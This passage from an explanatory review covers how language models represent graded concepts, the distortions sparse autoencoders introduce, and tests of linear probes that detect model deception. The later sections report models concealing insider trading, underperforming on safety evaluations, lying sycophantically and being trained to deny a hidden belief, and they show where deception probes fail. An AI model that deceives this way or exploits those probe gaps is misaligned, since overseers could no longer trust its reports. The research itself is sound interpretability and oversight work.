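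But a network can't do this for every combination of properties. A thousand properties form 499,500 pairs. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no functions, computing many new features takes far more width than storing them. The number of dimensions needed for storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m of these functions, given limits on its depth and parameters. Presumably a language model computes the combinations that help it predict text, and "an adult who agrees" is more likely to be among them than an arbitrary pair.

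### Whether people learn weighted sums more easily

This difficulty might not arise for human concepts if people found weighted sums easier to learn than other rules. Psychologists call two categories linearly separable if a weighted sum with a cut-off divides them perfectly. They have used this idea to test two theories of concepts.

In prototype models, people compare a case with a summary of the category's typical features and add up the evidence feature by feature. Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance scores work like this. In exemplar models, people compare the case with individual examples they remember. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposes an exemplar model that multiplies similarities across features, so one example that matches almost completely can count for more than several that match in part.

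Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, ran four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on how people classify things. The fourth used six corners of the cube, leaving out 000 and 111. One group learned to separate 110, 101 and 011 from 100, 010 and 001, which a cut-off on the sum can do. The other group learned to separate 001, 011 and 100 from 110, 010 and 101. No cut-off on a weighted sum can do this, because 011 and 100 together contain each property once, and so do 010 and 101, which leads to the same contradiction as the consent rule. Members of a category shared as many features on average in one task as in the other.

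Prototype models predict that the first task is easier, while exemplar models predict that the second is easier. If each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.3, a case in the first task has a similarity of 1.18 to its own category and 0.63 to the other, so about 65% of its total similarity is to the correct category. In the second task that share averages 71%, because two pairs of neighbouring corners belong to the same category.

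The original result was weak because each group had only 16 people, and only 11 people in total completed two rounds without an error. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, repeated the experiment with 270 students and simple geometric shapes. Students who learned categories that no weighted sum can separate gave 81% correct answers during training and 92% in the final test, compared with 75% and 84% for students who learned categories that a weighted sum can separate.

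The students in the easier-looking task then saw the two corners they hadn't trained on, 111 and 000. A weighted sum puts 111 firmly with the cases that have two of the three properties, and 000 with the cases that have one. The students grouped them this way 54% of the time, which is about chance. Those who had made no mistakes on the trained shapes did no better, so they had learned to accept cases with two properties but not the case with all three.

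This differs greatly from the English data on lying, where adding a property always raised a story's score. Six shapes are few enough to memorise, and Levering and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to categories with more members. Some earlier studies with larger or more distinct categories found an advantage for linearly separable ones.

Rosedahl and Ashby (2022) suggest in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty* that with yes-or-no features, a category's difficulty depends on the length of the shortest rule that describes it. That rule has a length of 5 for the inseparable categories in the 2020 experiment and 8 for the separable ones. Its length is 6 for "at least two of three" on all eight combinations of features, and also for two categories that no weighted sum can separate. In an experiment they cite, people's error rate was 6.5%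 for "at least two of three" and 6.1% and 7.5% for the other two.

Rosedahl and Ashby also had 120 students sort striped discs by the width and angle of the stripes, which vary by degree. Some learned categories with a straight boundary and others learned categories with a curved one, matched as closely as possible in other ways. The shape of the boundary made no difference. People evidently don't need their categories to be weighted sums, so researchers can't assume that human labels follow one. Even if a weighted sum fits "lie" well, that is no evidence that one will fit "consent" or "harm".

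### One unit or several

SAE units offer more ways to match a concept than a single probe, because researchers can require several units to be active at once. Zhang and colleagues prove which concepts such combinations can capture. The result depends on a concept's convex hull, which contains the activations of all its members and every weighted average of them. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

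For a finite number of cases, the conditions are:

- One ReLU unit can separate a concept if and only if the hull of its members doesn't touch the hull of the non-members.
- Several ReLU units that must all be active can separate it if and only if the hull of its members contains no non-member.

A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. If all the members are on that side, so are all their averages, and if all the non-members are on the other side, so are theirs. A single unit can therefore separate the two groups only if no average of members is also an average of non-members. When several units must all be active, each can exclude a different group of non-members, but none can exclude a non-member that is an average of members without also excluding a member.

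In the consent example, the average of the two valid cases, AB and CD, has each property to degree ½. The average of the two invalid cases, AC and BD, is the same, so the hulls intersect and no single unit can separate valid from invalid consent. Two units are enough if the first is active when 2B + C + D is above 1.5 and the second when 2A + C + D is above 1.5. Consent is then valid exactly when both are active. The adult whose parent agrees (AC) scores only 1 on the first unit, and the child who agrees alone (BD) scores only 1 on the second. A researcher would probably not have a name for what either unit represents.

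If the activations carry every property linearly, enough units acting together can separate any concept defined by yes-or-no properties, because each combination of those properties is a corner of a cube, and no corner is an average of other corners. Properties that vary by degree are harder. A dose of medicine can do harm by being too small or too large, and the average of a harmful small dose and a harmful large one may be safe, so no set of units that must all be active can pick out the harmful doses. Two units can pick out the safe doses, one testing for the minimum and the other for the maximum. A detector for harm would then have to flag any dose that fails either test.

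These results concern what suitable units could do, but training may not produce such units. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. A single unit could pick out a cluster at the edge perfectly. In the best of ten training runs, one ReLU unit reached an F1 score of 0.405 for a cluster surrounded by others, and seven together reached 0.887. But when a concept needs several units, its shape isn't always the reason. In one SAE, the cluster at the edge also needed three units to raise the F1 score from 0.475 to 0.996.

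Their experiment with sentences from Yelp reviews comes closer to a graded concept, since the labels are ratings from one to five stars. An ordinary linear classifier was best at separating one-star sentences from the rest and worst at separating four-star sentences. One would expect this of a scale, because a single cut-off isolates the bottom rating but four stars has neighbours on both sides. Even for one star, three ReLU units raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590. Each sentence got the rating of its whole review, so many labels probably didn't fit the sentence itself.

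The two conditions apply only to ReLU units. In a Top-K SAE, a unit is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the region where it is active can have several separate pieces. One Top-K unit can therefore sometimes replace several ReLU units. On the surrounded cluster, three Top-K units reached 0.958.

The conditions apply only to sharp sets, but researchers could treat a graded concept as a series of nested sharp sets, one for each cut-off, and check each set in turn. On the cube, the same direction works for "at least one", "at least two" and "all three". The theorems don't guarantee this for other concepts. For example, strict and loose versions of "harm" might each be separable by a single unit, but along different directions.

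## What sparse autoencoders do with graded concepts

A probe gives every text a score, but an SAE feature is off for most texts and on for a few, so it looks like a category with a sharp boundary. Part of that sharpness comes from how researchers build, train and name SAE features, and would appear even if the model represented the concept entirely by degree.

### Where the sharp edge comes from

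Suppose a model has one direction for "lie", and three statements have values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 along it. A ReLU SAE with a single unit for this direction is trained to minimise (x − a)² + λa, the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, where x is a statement's value and a is the strength the SAE gives it. The minimum is at a = x − λ/2, or at zero if x is below λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the three statements get strengths of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE misses the small amount of the concept in the first statement.

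Top-K has no penalty, but its cutoff varies from text to text. If k is 64, a unit with a score of 2 stays on only when fewer than 64 other units score higher. A white lie might therefore register in a plain sentence but not in one that covers many other topics. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a third rule, JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each unit and sets lower scores to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.49 becomes 0 and a score of 0.51 is unchanged. A plot of the resulting strengths would show a gap between 0 and 0.5 even if the original scores had none.

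The sparsity setting also affects which cases a unit picks out. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied units that seemed to detect a word's first letter in Gemma-2-2B. In SAEs with few active units per token, these units had high precision (most of the words that activated them began with the right letter) but low recall (they missed many words that did). In SAEs with many active units, they had low precision but high recall. The two settings act like a strict and a loose cut-off, but researchers choose them to balance sparsity against accuracy, not to suit any particular concept.

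Naming features from the texts that activate them most strongly makes them look even sharper, because those texts tend to be the clearest cases. Someone who had seen only robins and sparrows would not know that "bird" has difficult cases. Chanin and colleagues warn that the strongest examples can mislead. A plausible name is also weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and found that automatic explanations of the resulting features could still score highly.

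Researchers can check the weak activations as follows:

1. Sort texts by how strongly they activate the feature, and sample from every level, including zero.
2. Ask people to rate how well each text fits the proposed name, without telling them the strength.
3. Compare the ratings with the strengths, and calculate precision and recall.

If weakly activating texts partly fit the feature's name, the feature may track degree of membership. If they are unrelated to the name, the weak activations are probably noise or a second meaning. If they fit perfectly, activation strength measures something else, such as how prominent the topic is. Leask and colleagues did part of this check when they had GPT-4o-mini write explanations from texts that activated each unit to varying degrees. Texts that don't activate the feature matter too, because missed cases appear only among them.

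### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. In an early example from Anthropic, a small SAE had one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text), and a larger SAE had separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with features for commas and for question marks but none for punctuation in general.

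Chanin and colleagues found a simple case of splitting in Gemma-2-2B, where one unit responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". They detected splits like this by training a probe on the best unit and then on the best two. If the second unit raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, it probably covers part of the concept that the first one misses. This kind of splitting does little harm, since a researcher who finds both units can combine them.

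Splitting makes it hard to say how many features a concept has. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that splitting has no natural end. With enough units, the best solution to the SAE's objective gives each datapoint a unit pointing at it. Linguists had the same trouble when they split thematic roles.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is the sum of the two. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

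- It can switch on a "starts with S" unit and a "short" unit, each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2.
- It can switch on one unit whose direction combines the two, at strength √2, or about 1.41.

Both give a perfect reconstruction, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. In a Top-K SAE, it also frees a place for another unit. The SAE therefore tends to activate the "starts with S" unit on words such as "sand" but not on "short". A researcher who looked only at the unit's strongest examples would see a perfect "starts with S" feature.

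Chanin and colleagues found this in a real SAE. Unit 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it stayed off for "short", and unit 1085 came on instead. Unit 1085's direction had only about a fifth of unit 6510's alignment with a "starts with S" probe, but unit 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the probe's direction. Switching unit 1085 off made the model much less able to name the word's first letter, but it made little difference if the researchers first removed the part of the unit's direction that matched the probe.

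They also reproduced absorption with synthetic data. When four features occurred independently, an SAE with four units recovered them perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

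Dorrell's theory explains both splitting and absorption. If one feature is on only when another is (every labrador is a dog), an optimal dictionary can't keep both unless they point in the same direction. It can keep a set of categories that exclude each other, such as "labrador", "poodle" and "other dog". Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into such a set, so the absence of a general "dog" feature in a large SAE isn't evidence that the model lacks one. The theory covers an idealised SAE without a separate encoder, and its conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. An SAE for GPT-2 satisfied them on its training text for all 14 million pairs of features that Dorrell tested.

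If "lie" is a cluster concept, it has no strict parent of this kind, because a lie needn't be false. Its component properties usually occur together, but not always. Dorrell's conditions still allow two such properties to have separate units, even when they are highly correlated, if each is sometimes absent while the other is at full strength and both are sometimes absent together. Whether the SAE can keep falsity, disbelief and intent apart may therefore depend on the conflict cases in its training text.

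### Dictionaries of different sizes and seeds

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by adding units from a larger one to a smaller one. Some of these units improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated units already there. These duplicates could instead replace the similar units in the smaller SAE, and sometimes one duplicate resembled several of them.

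Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six units, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A large SAE might have nine units, one for each combination, and use only one. Its "blue square" unit is more specific, but it adds nothing that "blue" and "square" didn't already provide.

To test whether real units are combinations like this, they trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 units from a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each original unit. A unit for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right unit from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only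 55% of the variance in the directions.

A similar calculation shows how this could affect lying. Suppose falsity, disbelief and intent have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and an SAE has a single "lie" unit that points equally along all three. Ignoring the small reduction from the penalty, an ordinary lie activates the unit at √3, or 1.73. The pupil's statement, which lacks falsity, activates it at 2/√3, or 1.15, so by this measure it is two-thirds of a lie. Now suppose a larger SAE adds a unit for disbelief and intent without falsity. That unit reconstructs the pupil's statement perfectly on its own, and the "lie" unit switches off. By the same measure, the statement is no longer a lie at all, even though the model's activations have not changed.

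The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights, which researchers set with a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed. With about 131,000 units, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures don't conflict with Paulo and Belrose's, because the two teams used different models, dictionary sizes and measures.

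ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were much more consistent than Top-K SAEs, with fewer than 1% of their features unstable, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The unstable features in the Top-K SAEs mostly responded to things like punctuation and word fragments, and removing them did little damage. Their individual directions differed from one SAE to the next, but they spanned a similar space. In a simulation where 20 true features shared a single plane, SAEs found the plane but reproduced the individual features only about a quarter of the time.

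A researcher who finds a "deception" feature in one SAE should therefore look for it in others with different seeds and sizes. If it is missing, the researcher should next check whether a group of features covers the same space.

### Concepts as curves and surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a reason why groups matter more than single features. They replace each direction in the linear representation hypothesis with a curve or surface, which they call a manifold:

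x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on the i-th surface, and fᵢ places that surface in activation space. For "It's 40 degrees on Tuesday", the activation might include one point from a temperature curve and one from a circle of weekdays. A concept with a single direction is the special case where the surface is a ray. The researchers use this as a model to reason with and don't claim that real networks follow it exactly.

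They do provide evidence that such shapes exist. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts about weekdays formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a curved bowl organised by hue and lightness. The shape also affects what the model does. When they moved an activation step by step along the temperature curve, the model's next-word predictions changed smoothly through a series such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot".

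A flat space with only a few dimensions contains each surface. A circle needs two dimensions, for example, and a helix needs three. An SAE captures a surface if one small, fixed group of units can rebuild every point on it. Formally, there must be a group S, with no more units than the flat space has dimensions, such that

‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the surface,

where the sum runs over the units in S, dᵢ is a unit's direction, aᵢ is its strength at that point, and ε is the permitted error. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if the SAE rebuilds the surface well, some group of units spans exactly the right space, and no two directions in the dictionary overlap too much. For a circle, the cosine of the angle between any two directions must be below 1/3. The proof assumes an ideal way of choosing the strengths, which a trained encoder only approximates.

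An SAE that doesn't capture a surface can still cover it piece by piece, as tiles cover a floor. Weekdays illustrate the three possibilities:

| Regime | What the units do | Which units are on together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | two units span the circle, and their strengths together give the day | the same two every day |
| Shattering | each day has its own unit | almost none |
| Dilution | a dozen units each cover a few neighbouring days | several at a time, in changing groups |

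Shattering makes a smooth concept look like a set of separate categories. Someone who found only the Tuesday unit would see a crisp feature and miss the circle. Dilution is worse for interpretation, because no single unit has a clear meaning and the group is larger than it needs to be. All three can give an accurate reconstruction, so researchers can't tell from a low error which one they have.

The team first tested this on artificial data, with 48 surfaces of eight types (including circles, spheres and helices) in a space of 128 dimensions. Each example combined four surfaces. They trained Top-K SAEs with 512 units and values of k from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the surfaces best when k was about 4. At lower values, unrelated surfaces shared units, and at higher values, many redundant units activated for each point.

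They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they picked the units that explained the most and counted how many it took to rebuild the surface. The reconstruction kept improving as they added units well beyond the number of dimensions the surface needed, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some units that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

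This would help explain why features vary between seeds, since there are many ways to tile the same surface. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs of different designs agreed closely in how they described any given surface, even though their individual directions matched poorly. It would also explain why steering with a single feature often works badly, because pushing along one tile's direction takes the activation off the curved surface.

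### Putting the pieces back together

Bhalla and colleagues propose regrouping units by when they are active:

1. For each text, record every unit as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1).
2. Fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It makes the probability of a pattern proportional to exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ). Each h reflects how often one unit is on. Each J measures whether two units tend to be on together, after allowing for all the others.
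3. Group units that have strong links, whether positive or negative, and check that each group forms a shape with few dimensions.

Negative links count because the Monday and Thursday units belong to the same circle even though they are rarely on together. Similar directions are a poor guide because units covering different parts of a surface can point in different directions. In a comparison of five measures, the Ising links and a simpler measure of how often units are on together separated colours, days and temperature most clearly. The test was small, with only three units per concept.

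Without any labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in a Llama SAE. It also found a group nobody had been looking for that tracked how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround. When units respond to several things, the links between them become hard to interpret.

### Quantities and bundles

Days, temperature, age and colour each vary along one or more quantities. A model can place a temperature of 40 degrees on a curve between 30 and 50. If the three properties of lying are yes-or-no, however, its possible cases are the corners of a cube, and there is no smooth path from honesty to lying on which to place the pupil's statement. That statement differs in kind from the polite guest's, even though each has two of the three properties.

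An SAE could capture a bundle with three units, one for each property, whose strengths would give any case's position in the cube. The equivalent of shattering would be a unit for every combination of properties, like the nine coloured shapes in Leask and colleagues' example. Ordinary lies would then have one crisp unit, and each kind of conflict case would have another or none. We can't tell from the evidence on weekdays and years whether SAEs capture bundles or shatter them.

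Bhalla and colleagues treat formality and political bias, their closest examples to moral or social concepts, as single scales. But formality may be a bundle of properties, since a sentence can be polite but full of slang, or rude but grammatically stiff. A direct test would need texts for every combination of the component properties, as in Coleman and Kay's eight stories, and would check which units activate for each. The first-letter tests of absorption don't test graded concepts, because "starts with S" has an exact definition.

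### Hierarchies and interference

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), by Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, tests whether SAEs keep general and specific concepts together. In a good hierarchy, "tennis" should be present whenever "tennis racket" is, and stronger evidence for the racket should go with stronger evidence for tennis. The researchers trained six kinds of SAE on models that process images and linked features that tended to be active together. Most of the resulting hierarchies had only two levels. Some groupings made sense, such as chickens with roosters, hens and eggs, but others were based on a shared word, such as a "pool" feature that covered both swimming pools and billiard tables.

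They also found a soft form of absorption, in which the general feature stays on but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. SAEs designed to learn features at several levels reduced ordinary absorption but still had the soft form. If text SAEs behave the same way, the strength of a general feature is a poor measure of how well a case fits the concept. A flagrant lie about money could activate a "lie" feature less than a borderline lie, because a "financial fraud" feature already represents part of what the "lie" feature otherwise would.

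Overlap between directions makes the strengths even harder to interpret. If two units are on at strength 1 and their directions have a cosine of 0.5, the rebuilt activation has a component of 1.5 along each direction. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), Costa and Tolooshams point out that this matters only when the units are on together. They measure a pair's interference as the product of the cosine, how often both units are on, and the average product of their strengths when they are. If the two units above are on together in 10% of texts, always at strength 1, their interference is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05.

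Interactions between units were large in SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M. In the usual design, where the encoder and decoder have separate directions, their sizes added up, regardless of sign, to roughly 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstructed activations. The properties that make up a cluster concept usually occur together, so any overlap between their units would have more effect than overlap between units for unrelated concepts such as "lie" and "Tuesday". The interaction measure doesn't show whether splitting or absorption has occurred, and large interactions don't necessarily make the reconstruction worse.

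### Sparse autoencoders against probes

Researchers who know which concept they want and have labelled examples will probably do better with a plain probe. Chanin and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe for each letter of the alphabet and compared each probe with the SAE unit that matched it best. Results varied widely across the public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, but none did as well as the probes. Absorption explains some of the misses. Chanin and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unreliable classifiers, which matters most when someone needs to catch every case of a behaviour such as deception.

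Bhalla and colleagues cite similar findings. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs were of limited use for probing, and simple baselines beat SAEs at steering in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues.

Comparing a probe with a single SAE feature is somewhat lopsided, because researchers train the probe for one concept but don't train the SAE for any particular one. They can also train a probe on several SAE features, which helps when the SAE has simply split the concept among them. But if they have the labels to do this, they can train the probe directly on the model's activations and avoid losing the information that the SAE discards.

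The best defence of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody has labelled, such as measurement uncertainty. Leask and colleagues also think SAEs can be useful without finding a model's true basic units, and they advise trying several sizes for each task. For a cluster concept, an SAE might suggest component properties that researchers left off their list, such as the danger to the patient in the story of the nurse. If a feature for danger activated whenever a model judged such stories, researchers could label examples of danger and train a probe on them.

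## Tests of probes for deception and harm

Most attempts to detect deception from a model's activations use linear probes. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described the usual benchmark in 2025. They placed the same simple factual statements after each of two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received.

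*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a precaution in this design meant to keep the probe from learning whether a statement is true. Researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that follows. To score a new response, they average the probe's scores over the response's tokens.

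The probe did surprisingly well on situations unlike its training data, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. But it also raised false alarms. Avi Parrack and colleagues found that it often flagged fiction and role-play, and Natarajan and colleagues found the same for fiction. A probe that separated plain factual statements from everything else would make the same mistakes.

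One of the headline results was also too high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by the average score of its tokens. With the cut-off set from averages, the probe caught 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC.

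### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on the model Gemma-2-9B-IT to find out what makes them work. They varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

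They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. In this design, positive and negative examples differ only in the instruction, so a probe can learn anything that distinguishes the two instructions, including their wording.

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 classification, such as white lies, bluffs, concealment and overt lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses:

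| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten test sets |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each test set | 0.797 |

The 0.797 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the winning probe for each test set after seeing the results. The highest of 16 scores would beat a typical score even if the probes differed only by luck. To test whether luck explained the result, they chose the best probe on half of each test set and ranked all the probes again on the other half. The same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so luck alone doesn't explain the winning probes' higher scores.

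The researchers also generated test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 cases, but it was among the top three in only eight. Many of the probes seem to detect much the same thing. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so the 16 kinds don't each have a separate direction.

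The original probe did worst on a set of questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew. It scored 0.374, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about a software fault before two crashes. The original probe flagged the truthful answer, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not.

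For nine of the ten test sets, a probe trained on part of the set scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate deceptive from honest responses in those settings, but a direction that works in one setting often fails in another.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* examines these failures in Llama 3.3 70B. Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and did well on the other four.

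The probes did badly on two further sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One set contained sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's.

The other set, which the researchers call expectation-inverted, consists of conflict cases, in which falsity does not coincide with misleading the listener. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a listener would expect false statements. A true statement then violates the expectation and counts as a lie, while a false one counts as honest. A probe trained on this set scored only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so it tended to rank true and false statements in the wrong order.

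These labels are open to dispute. The false statements resemble the polite guest's praise in Coleman and Kay's stories, and the true ones resemble the woman's misleading remark about her ex-boyfriend. Both English and Indonesian speakers rated the guest's praise as more of a lie than the woman's remark. A probe that "fails" on this set may therefore be classifying lies the way most people do.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single set fails to find it. They also looked for narrower directions by erasing the general ones and training new probes on what was left. Each set still had directions that worked on it but were close to chance on the others. After erasing the directions for one kind of truth, they also found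 probes that transferred to some of the other kinds but failed on the rest. The "spectrum" in the paper's title is this range from general to narrow directions.

How far apart a model represents different kinds of lie also depends on its training. In Llama 70B, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the training that turns the model into a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. Part of what separates sycophantic lies from other lies inside the model therefore comes from this later training, not from the concept of lying.

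### Predicting transfer

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the test set. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, explained 56% of the variance in transfer scores. A version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98%:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

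Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number in an activation varies and how the numbers vary together. Parts of the activation that hardly change have little effect on the result.

Suppose an activation has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The probes give nearly the same score to every text because the second number barely varies. Their Mahalanobis similarity is 0.995, but their ordinary cosine is −0.92, which makes them look almost opposite.

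The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain the 98%. A probe trained on the test set is nearly always right there, so another probe does well to the extent that it gives similar scores. Calculating the measure requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will miss a kind of lie they haven't collected.

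The finding that narrow truth directions steer a model better than the general one is also limited, because the researchers tested only factual questions and most of the narrow directions came from factual data. Steering changed the difference between the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer by an average of +0.05 for the narrow directions and −0.07 for the general one. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered this difference more than the general one did. Ying and colleagues think the choice of test probably explains the pattern, so it is weak evidence that general directions are useless for steering.

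### Instructed, spontaneous and trained deception

Researchers often create deceptive responses by telling a model to lie, but they worry about models that deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. To test spontaneous deception, Luikham gave the model a fact and a situation in which it could gain by hiding that fact.

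A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous deception. A probe trained on instructed deception can rely on the instruction as a clue, which is missing when the model deceives unprompted. The labels also differed, since the instruction determined the label in the instructed setting and another language model judged the responses in the spontaneous setting.

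Transfer was much worse when the probe had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly classified over 99% of honest responses but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, and it labelled most spontaneous deception as honest.

The asymmetry was reversed for steering, where directions from instructed deception generally changed the model's behaviour more, even on prompts where the deception was spontaneous. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could hardly detect spontaneous deception (53% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on deceptive and on honest responses).

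Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie. One model behaves as if it knows that the user is female, for instance by choosing feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief, because a model trained to say that the sky is green isn't lying if it has come to believe it or is just repeating a phrase.

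On prompted lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85. A new probe, which reads a model's activations when it answers "Did you lie?", had a median of 0.81. On trained lies, the median fell to 0.52 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe and 0.65 for the new one.

Training does not fully explain the Goldowsky-Dill probe's poor results, because the probe was also close to chance when the researchers used a prompt, with no training, to make a model hide the user's gender. Its AUROC on the trained models was still 0.75, so it often ranked lies above honest answers but had its cut-off in the wrong place. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted model, so training probably caused its poor results on the trained models.

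### Lie types and shared templates

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together. No single type was best on every test set. On one test set, in which models deny knowing how to do something hazardous, an ordinary logistic regression scored 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. A probe trained on half of that set scored about 0.95 on the other half.

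Cooney and colleagues found labelling errors in this family of tests, but random errors would push a score towards 0.5, not far below it. Something else must have made the probe rank the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. One possible explanation is that a model denying hazardous knowledge is doing what its safety training rewards, whereas the lies in the probe's training data went against the model's usual behaviour.

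Moustafa and colleagues' mixture of all three types was never the best training set. This seems to contradict Ying and colleagues' success with combined training, but only Ying and colleagues' mixture included examples from every test set. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions that Natarajan and colleagues had written, the median accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Variety seems to help mainly when it includes the kind of lie that the probe has to detect.

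Moustafa and colleagues also compared deception probes on Gemma-2-27B's activations with probes on SAE features computed from those activations. The SAE probes did about as well on two of the four test sets and slightly worse on the other two.

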